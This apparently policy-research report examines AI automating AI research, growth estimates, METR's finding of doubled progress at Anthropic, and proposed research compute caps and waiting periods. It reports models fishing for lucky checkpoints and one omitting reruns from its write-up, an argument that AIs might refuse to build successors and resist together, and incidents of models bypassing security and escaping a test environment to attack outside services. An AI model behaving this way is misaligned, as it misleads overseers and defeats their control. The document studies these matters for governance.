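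Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, and figures from Whitfill and colleagues allow a rough estimate of it. In their main model, where experiments are the only constraint, the ratio equals the logarithm of yearly growth in software efficiency divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research compute. They estimate that efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. They also find that OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the length of tasks its models could complete, which was about 3.3-fold a year. These figures give a ratio of about 1.05.

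That is barely above 1, the threshold in the table's first row, and a small error in either growth rate would put it below. The ratio would be higher if the number of researchers grew more slowly than compute, because the same progress would then have come from less effort. But the threshold rises to 2 if better software multiplies only labour and labour's share is one half. So we can't tell from these figures whether automated research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

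### Progress with less compute

A 2026 modelling exercise used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI takes over AI research, to estimate how much a tenfold cut in research compute would slow a company down. In the exercise, the cut comes when the company reaches a milestone and falls evenly on experiments, AI researchers and training. The company then takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone as one whose compute stays constant, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, it takes about five times as long.

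The slowdown is less than tenfold because a company whose computing power is cut still has its best model, which it can go on improving and use for research. Progress falls to a tenth of its earlier pace at first, then partly recovers as better software makes up for some of the missing chips. The slowdown stays close to tenfold if new ideas are very hard to find but is much smaller if they are easy to find, so a compute limit delays an explosion least in the conditions that most favour one.

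Several of these numbers are uncertain. One important input, how strongly software progress depends on experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The simulation may also understate the slowdown, because it assumes that the company never has to train a model from scratch, which would be very slow with a tenth of the chips. The comparison company's compute is also held fixed, so the loss would be larger against a rival that keeps buying chips.

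Whitfill and colleagues are more pessimistic about progress without new chips. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and if compute stopped growing, growth in the time horizon would fade towards zero.

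They applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown means that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as their theory requires, though the rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

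The forecast rules out an explosion driven by software alone because it assumes that experiments are the only constraint. If that assumption is right, a permanent limit on compute should work very well. The AI Futures Model also makes experiments the main bottleneck, but in its simulations the company with a tenth of the compute still reaches an explosion, several years later. Both calculations use data from before the 2026 acceleration.

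### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR had unusual access to evidence about that acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between mid-August and late October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

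METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

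METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers go faster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of internal models. A regulator that relied on public information would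 have learned about the acceleration late, if at all.

Anthropic has its own thresholds for automated research, and outsiders have disagreed with the company about when it crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

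*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grows as before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If both matter about equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times. Months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, which brings the estimate to about ten. This is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

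Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI deserves 80% of the credit for that acceleration. A company whose researchers get faster has reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, and finds that AI's share falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute. By the same formula, a tenfold cut in research compute would make software progress about 2.8 times slower with labour unchanged. Tadepalli takes this as support for rules that restrict research compute.

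A doubling is far short of the tenfold speed-up in the 2023 survey's definition of an intelligence explosion. It also doesn't show that λ exceeds β, because a one-off improvement in coding tools would also speed up research for a while, until ideas got harder to find and progress slowed again. To tell the two apart, we need to see whether the pace rises again as each new model is used in the research, and one year is too short for that.

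### Research without the researchers

Anthropic's acceleration came from people and AI working together. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of what models can do alone. The testers gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique people recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

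Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared over the same running time. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, so human researchers had to check everything.

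Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning it, but neither model fully solved the task. Carrying out a research idea was evidently difficult even for a model that already knew it. Other researchers had found in July 2026 that AI agents could do the engineering in AI research but struggled with critical parts of the remaining work.

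This is compatible with METR's finding. AI can greatly speed up a research department by writing code and running experiments while people choose the problems and throw out bad results. Even if people make only a few per cent of the decisions, as Anthropic reports, those decisions may matter most. The growth law describes research that AI does by itself, and on this evidence that stage had not arrived by October 2026. But Epoch AI's test covered one technique and a few models, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

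### Whether AI would build its successor

Even if a model could do all the research, the loop would continue only if the model actually did it. In a May 2024 paper, Salib argues that a more capable successor threatens the model that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. Its aims might differ, and it would be better at getting its way. Giving the successor the same programmed goal wouldn't remove the danger, because training can instil aims that were only correlated with the reward. Salib's example is a system that was rewarded for opening chests but learned to collect keys, even when it had more keys than chests to open.

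Salib thinks that recognising this danger is easier than improving AI, and that improving AI is easier than solving alignment. If so, models would start avoiding self-improvement before they could do it safely. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the AI systems could decide, and that these systems could cooperate to resist pressure to keep improving.

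For now, however, a company decides whether to build the next model. Sol post-trained Luna when OpenAI asked it to, and Anthropic's progress sped up as its models took on more of the research. Future models may refuse to work on their successors, but a developer that noticed this could retrain them, and would have strong commercial reasons to.

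## Rules that limit the pace of AI research directly

A developer with commercial reasons to automate its research is unlikely to hold back for long unless a law restrains both it and its rivals. Two kinds of rule proposed in 2026 would do this directly. A research compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a developer may use for capabilities research. A research waiting period makes a developer wait a fixed time before using a new model to help build more capable ones.

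### The proposals of August 2026

Much of the detailed work on these rules comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the AI Futures Model. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for US law.

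The simplest rule is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A milder rule would set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Another option would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious rule would limit the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

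A minimum share for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel their other research. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about it than any regulator. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But if publication exposed valuable production code, the company might keep its best methods out of safety research, making that research less useful. For this reason, the group would start the minimum at about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

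In August the AI Futures Project thought the risk limit would be the best of the four if governments could run it well, but it expected companies to press the assessors to find their models safe. A compute rule gives companies less to argue about, and a government cannot easily use it to punish a company it dislikes, because the same percentage applies to everyone. By December the group's writers preferred compute caps, at least for now.

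### Counting research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) describes how a cap might operate. The company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long, and with which model and data. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's example disclosure, 64% of computing power goes to capability research, 19% to customers, 4% to misuse monitoring and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle.

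Any job that improves capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean concede that many cases are borderline, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with the exempt computing power.

A longer version on a separate website, Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggests a disclosure every two weeks describing perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as something other than capability research. The website also lists ways to cheat, such as running experiments on outside chips that the company doesn't report, or putting capability research in the wrong category. Staff under pressure to stay below the cap could do this without lying outright, by resolving doubtful cases in the company's favour.

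A company could also use its customers to get around the cap. It could let an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buy the data, or it could train on its customers' conversations. In both cases, the computing power would appear to be used for serving customers. The August proposal would ban both practices. Auditors would also have no transcripts from customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data.

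Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company is under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all its computing power, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21% for capability research, which is 40% more than the law allows.

### What a 15% cap would do

In the growth law described earlier, the speed of software progress is proportional to *C*^λ, where *C* is research compute. Cutting research from 64% of a developer's computing power to 15% reduces *C* to 15/64, or about 0.23, of its former value. If λ is 0.5, progress runs at √0.23, or about 0.48, of its former speed at every level of efficiency. The hypothetical explosion that reached infinite efficiency in two years would then take a little over four.

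This calculation assumes a fixed stock of chips. A cap on the *share* allows research compute to grow along with the total. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that rate, a developer that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would be back to its original amount of research compute in 12.6 months. From then on, its research compute would follow the path it would have taken without the cap, 12.6 months late. The developer would also have made some progress in the meantime, so the cap must delay it by less than that:

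maximum delay = ln(old share / new share) / (growth rate of total computing power)

The growth rate is continuous, so doubling every six months means a rate of ln 2 per half-year. λ doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how close the delay comes to the maximum. The table shows how the cap would affect progress that would otherwise take 18 months.

| λ | Speed just after the cut | Delay with a fixed stock of chips | Delay if total compute doubles every six months |
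|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 of the former speed | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 19 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 0.23 | 59 months | 12 months |

Gan gets a similar result for a smaller cut. If a developer halves its research share in a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months, it finishes 4.1 months late when compute doubles every six months, and 7.5 months late when compute doesn't grow.

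Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is plausible on these figures, but it is close to the longest delay a constant percentage cap can produce while compute doubles twice a year. If compute grew 2.8-fold a year, the longest delay would be about 17 months.

The estimate also depends on how much of its computing a developer devoted to research before the cap. The 64% comes from an invented example, and a developer that starts with a smaller research share loses less. The estimate holds only if all the developers able to start an intelligence explosion comply from January, their auditors catch most of the cheating, and the cap doesn't make developers buy chips faster. The cap might do that, because a developer limited to 15% can still do more research by buying more chips, and serving more customers could bring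 in the money for them.

Limiting research to a fixed percentage of compute would lower research compute once but would not slow its later growth. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress depends on that growth, so progress would slow while the cut took effect and then recover. A longer slowdown would need a percentage that kept falling or a limit on the absolute amount of research compute. One proposal for such a limit combines a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax below that cap and a separate cap on single training runs.

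Repealing the cap could cause a sudden acceleration. The developer would still own all its chips and could move them from customers back to research, raising research compute more than fourfold. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training compute can cause rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or is evaded, and if progress can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been. A percentage cap makes catching up easier because the chips are already running. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year's delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend the year on a more durable policy.

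### How a waiting period would work

A waiting period needs a definite start date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to set one. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Before using one, it would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact parameters. For a set number of days, it could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90.

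Under this proposal, the developer could continue training during the wait. If the law also stopped training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints, and untried improvements would pile up. In an emergency, an auditor could release one checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already doing damage.

The law would also need to define what counts as a new model. If the wait applied only to models much better than the previous one, a developer could advance in many small steps and never wait. Annawang's proposal compares each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so that small steps add up. A developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty, but someone would still have to measure whether the model was substantially more capable.

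A developer might also run a forbidden model on chips that the auditor doesn't monitor. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research inputs has this weakness, including waiting periods that don't limit computing power. To show that no new model was writing experimental code, a company would have to account for almost all its chips. The logs designed for a cap would therefore also help enforce a waiting period.

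### Six generations with a delay

Suppose the first generation of models takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on. Six generations take about 12 months. If each must also wait before it can work on the next, the times become:

| Wait for each model | Time for six generations | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | None |
| 14 days | 15 months | 3 months |
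| 60 days | 24 months | 12 months |
| 90 days | 30 months | 18 months |

By the sixth generation, the research takes less than a week. A 14-day wait then more than triples the time for that generation, whereas it barely affects the first. A cap, by contrast, has most of its effect at the start and weakens as the stock of chips grows. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, favour using both. If only one is possible, they slightly prefer the cap, but would support whichever is more feasible. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had argued for blocking internal use instead of moving compute away from research.

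The delays in the table are upper bounds because they assume that research stops during each wait, when it actually continues with the older models. If a new model makes research twice as fast as its predecessor does, a company that spends 90 days with the predecessor still does work that would take 45 days with the new model, so it loses 45 days. If the two models are nearly equal, the wait causes almost no delay.

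Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such rules in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays were well under half of those in the table, because research continued with a model only slightly behind the newest one.

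The AI Futures Project's own nine-month rule would make developers use much older models. The group expects the rule to affect them most if AI improves very fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far weaker than the newest one. If progress stayed slow, the rule would hold developers back less, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it.

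Estimates in days depend heavily on the takeoff model behind them. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed the AI Futures Project's assumption about how quickly AI learns to judge whether a measured improvement is valuable in real use. AI able to outdo top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027 if that learning is rapid and in February 2029 if it is slow. That change alone moves the date by 20 months, far more than either of the waits that Gould and Bostock tested.

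### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in a September essay and made a more specific proposal on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He recommends legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and set rules for pacing the frontier more broadly. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

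The speed limit would be a waiting period for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei points out that companies have used AI in their research for years, such as to write code that filters data. He thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor without any human help or understanding, and that it would be dangerous for any company to use one this way. The law has to draw a line somewhere between these two uses, and he considers a waiting period a promising way to do it.

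As an experiment, Anthropic itself will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to improve future models during the first 14 days after training it. The company also delayed pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of data, for its next model from November until at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), it used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, that he might extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, and that the 14-day period might get longer.

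Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

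The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed six more generations before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its own AI, and no progress during the waits. Under those assumptions, the waits would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days in total. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September essay to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate. Häggström also objected that Anthropic was leaving the longer wait to legislation that would bind its competitors too. He thought a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do.

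Häggström's 84 days is the upper bound for six generations, and the simulation's 37 days is less than half of that. The bound depends on the number of generations, and twenty short ones would raise it to 280 days, but Häggström suspected that even six was too many.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more favourable in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He generously assumes that it would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. On that assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, these delays would be about two and four weeks respectively.

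Postponing the training run had a much smaller effect in the same model. A six-week delay to pretraining put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. Research continued during the six weeks, so the training run could use what Anthropic had learned.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development and an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and resume it, slowly, only if negotiations with China failed. Amodei would block the training or use of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards, whereas Lifland would rather cap research compute, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

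### California's SB 27

On December 8, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines the cap and the waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and advised one of its co-sponsors on it. Both rules would apply to "very large frontier developers" from April 1, 2027. A company would qualify if it had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including salaries, in the previous 12 months.

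The cap would cover training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The waiting period would run from the last change to a model's parameters. Until it ended, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it, and run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training methods. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety.

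The bill leaves both crucial numbers blank. Under the growth law with λ at 0.5, a cap of 15% would initially slow a developer at 64% by about half, a cap of 30% by about a third, and a cap of 60% by only 3%. A company could therefore support the bill and still weaken it by lobbying over either number.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could do its research with these smaller models, which would be exempt from the waiting period and perhaps from the cap. They think software is probably already improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform older models that have completed a waiting period of several months. They want the legislature to remove or revise the exemption.

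How soon exempt models could defeat the waiting period depends on how fast software improves. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 22 months before a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one that had taken 10^26, so the exemption would do little to weaken a six-month wait for models of the larger size. But the estimate predates the acceleration of 2026. If efficiency rose a hundredfold a year, the smaller model would catch up in six months. The exemption would therefore weaken the rule most during an intelligence explosion.

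Developers would have to publish reports on their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, but the bill requires no independent check of these reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations, so a company with many kinds of chips could pick the counting method and assign its chips in whatever way made its research share look smallest.

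A developer might also avoid the law by shifting enough work to smaller models to fall below the $1 billion threshold, which counts only spending on research on models above 10^25 FLOP. Start-ups could pay to use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any wait, and their work would not count against the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would get back to the developer.

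Only the state's Attorney General could enforce the bill, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine for each violation is the greater of $1 million a day and a percentage of worldwide revenue, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. A frontier developer might be willing to pay $1 million a day for a lead in research, so whether the fine deters violations depends largely on the percentage.

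Lifland and colleagues say that the bill might gain a year or so, on a quite optimistic view. One of their colleagues at the AI Futures Project has a median date of May 2027 for AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and the others' medians fall later that year. If these forecasts are right, even an April start could be too late. A federal law might also override the bill. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he would let Congress override states on matters such as deepfakes and labelling, but not on frontier AI.

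### Who should give up the computing power

Most of these proposals take computing power from capability research and give some of it to safety. A government could instead leave capability research alone and take the extra computing power for safety from customers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two approaches in a model of a single developer. At the start, 50% of the developer's computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator tries to minimise the probability that people permanently lose control of AI, without harming customers too much or delaying any capability by more than a year.

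In Gan's model, the danger at any moment is:

danger per month = (*h* + *k* · speed of progress) · e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating AI at its current capability for a month, *k* is the danger of each step up in capability, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. Slower research gives *S* more time to grow before each step, but it also means more months at each level, each carrying the danger *h*. Customers also lose, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when the research is finished.

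The answer depends on how much computing power customers can use after that point. In Gan's main calculation, if they would get more than 63.5% of it, the better way to increase safety is to take computing power from them during the takeoff. If they would get less, capability research should give up some too. Customers would get 95% if the developer could switch all its research chips to serving them, so the computing power for safety should come from customers. If the research chips couldn't be used to serve customers, they would get 45%, and some of the computing power for safety should come from research as well.

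If customers give up a modest amount of computing power, mostly early in the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. This seems to weaken the case for a cap, although taking computing power from customers makes an intelligence explosion safer without delaying any capability.

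The probabilities follow from certain judgements and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut that probability to 40%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the research is finished and that the developer obeys the regulator perfectly. If safety research were less productive than Gan assumes, computing power taken from customers would reduce the danger less.

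The result also depends on how much computing power research uses. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of it, slowing that research harms customers so little that research becomes the better place to cut, even if they could use every chip it released. Gan cites a frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. That share includes capability research, safety work and any free service. If most of it is capability research, even a regulator who cared only about safety and customers would have reason to cap research.

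## How licensing, testing, disclosure and building rules affect frontier developers

No American or European law in force at the end of 2026 capped a developer's research compute or made it wait before using a new model in its own research. The laws that applied to frontier developers dealt with catastrophic risk and mostly required companies to describe how they managed it. Such laws could still slow research if they cost a lot to follow, took up researchers' time or delayed the sales that pay for chips. Planning and electricity rules could also slow research by delaying when developers can use new chips.

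### The laws at the end of 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with large revenues to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

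The European Union's AI Act covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Act's two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The European AI Office can add smaller models to the upper tier.

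| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | All developers of such models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
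| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The compute threshold makes a large difference to how many models a rule covers. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI that found only three models above 10^26 FLOP, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Such counts rely on outsiders' estimates and may miss models. For example, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York expects Anthropic to register as well.

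In July 2026, Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In September, California set criteria for AI auditors and ordered a public register of auditors by 2029, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports, but it did not require frontier developers to use them. Days later, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft further safety rules.

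Congress had not overridden any of these state laws by early December. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it, and that December President Trump created a task force to challenge such laws in court. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably cover the research cap in California's SB 27, so the draft could replace a limit on research with a duty to disclose. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws but let the federal government block a model it considers unsafe.

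### How a duty becomes a delay

A law delays a model's release only if it requires something time-consuming to happen first. The text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate requires a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its release, so a developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time. A system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a model, meets this requirement if it contains the required information.

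The Illinois audits don't delay releases either. An auditor checks once a year whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, and new models come out between audits. A law that required an outside evaluation of each model before release would delay every launch by the length of the evaluation. Early or intermediate versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required some form of outside evaluation, but the final versions only require developers to say whether and how they use it.

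The duty to follow the framework is the one most likely to cause a long delay. Suppose a company's framework promises stronger security before the company makes extensive internal use of a model above some level of capability. If a model reaches that level before the security work is done, the company must finish the work or break the law, which could hold up research for months. But the company wrote the promise, and under the RAISE Act it can weaken that promise by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less in the first place.

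Liability depends on harm, so it can apply whether or not the company has released the model. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue, but it leaves ordinary injury law in place, and a victim of such an attack might sue under that. A developer that expected large damages might test a model for longer before giving it to its own researchers, but no one would have a claim over faster research that caused no harm.

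Requiring approval before release, as in the Senate draft, could delay sales the most, but it might briefly speed up research. Suppose a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research and 45% for customers, as in Gan's model. A regulator blocks the new model, so the developer gives research the third of the customers' share that it had set aside for the launch. Research compute rises by 30%, which speeds up software progress by about 14% under the growth law described earlier, with λ at 0.5. A long block would eventually slow research, because the company would earn less and buy fewer chips.

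### What compliance costs

Good figures on compliance costs for frontier developers are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The study predates the duties on general-purpose models, which involve much harder testing.

The cost of expert staff gives a rough upper range for the cost of compliance. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre 184 staff and $84 million a year, or about $460,000 a person. At that rate, a developer that employed 100 people on compliance would spend about $46 million a year. That is less than 1% of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

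If all the money came out of research compute, and compute doubled every six months, the company would fall about two and a half days behind, according to the formula for the maximum delay from a cap. Even 1,000 compliance staff would set it back less than four weeks. A company with a $1 billion research budget would lose about 12 days by employing 100. These estimates leave out the time of senior researchers, who may be the only people able to answer an auditor's questions and whom the company can't quickly replace by spending more.

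Most of the fines are also small for companies of this size. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company that fails to register is fined $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalty and its share of the regulator's costs. The European fines are much larger. A 3% fine on a developer with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

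### Launches that came late

Europeans have repeatedly waited longer than Americans for AI products. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information. Bard launched there a month later. In June 2024, Apple held back AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. iPhone users there got the features in spring 2025, about five months after Americans did. Meta withheld a Llama model that could interpret images from the EU, and blamed unpredictable European regulation.

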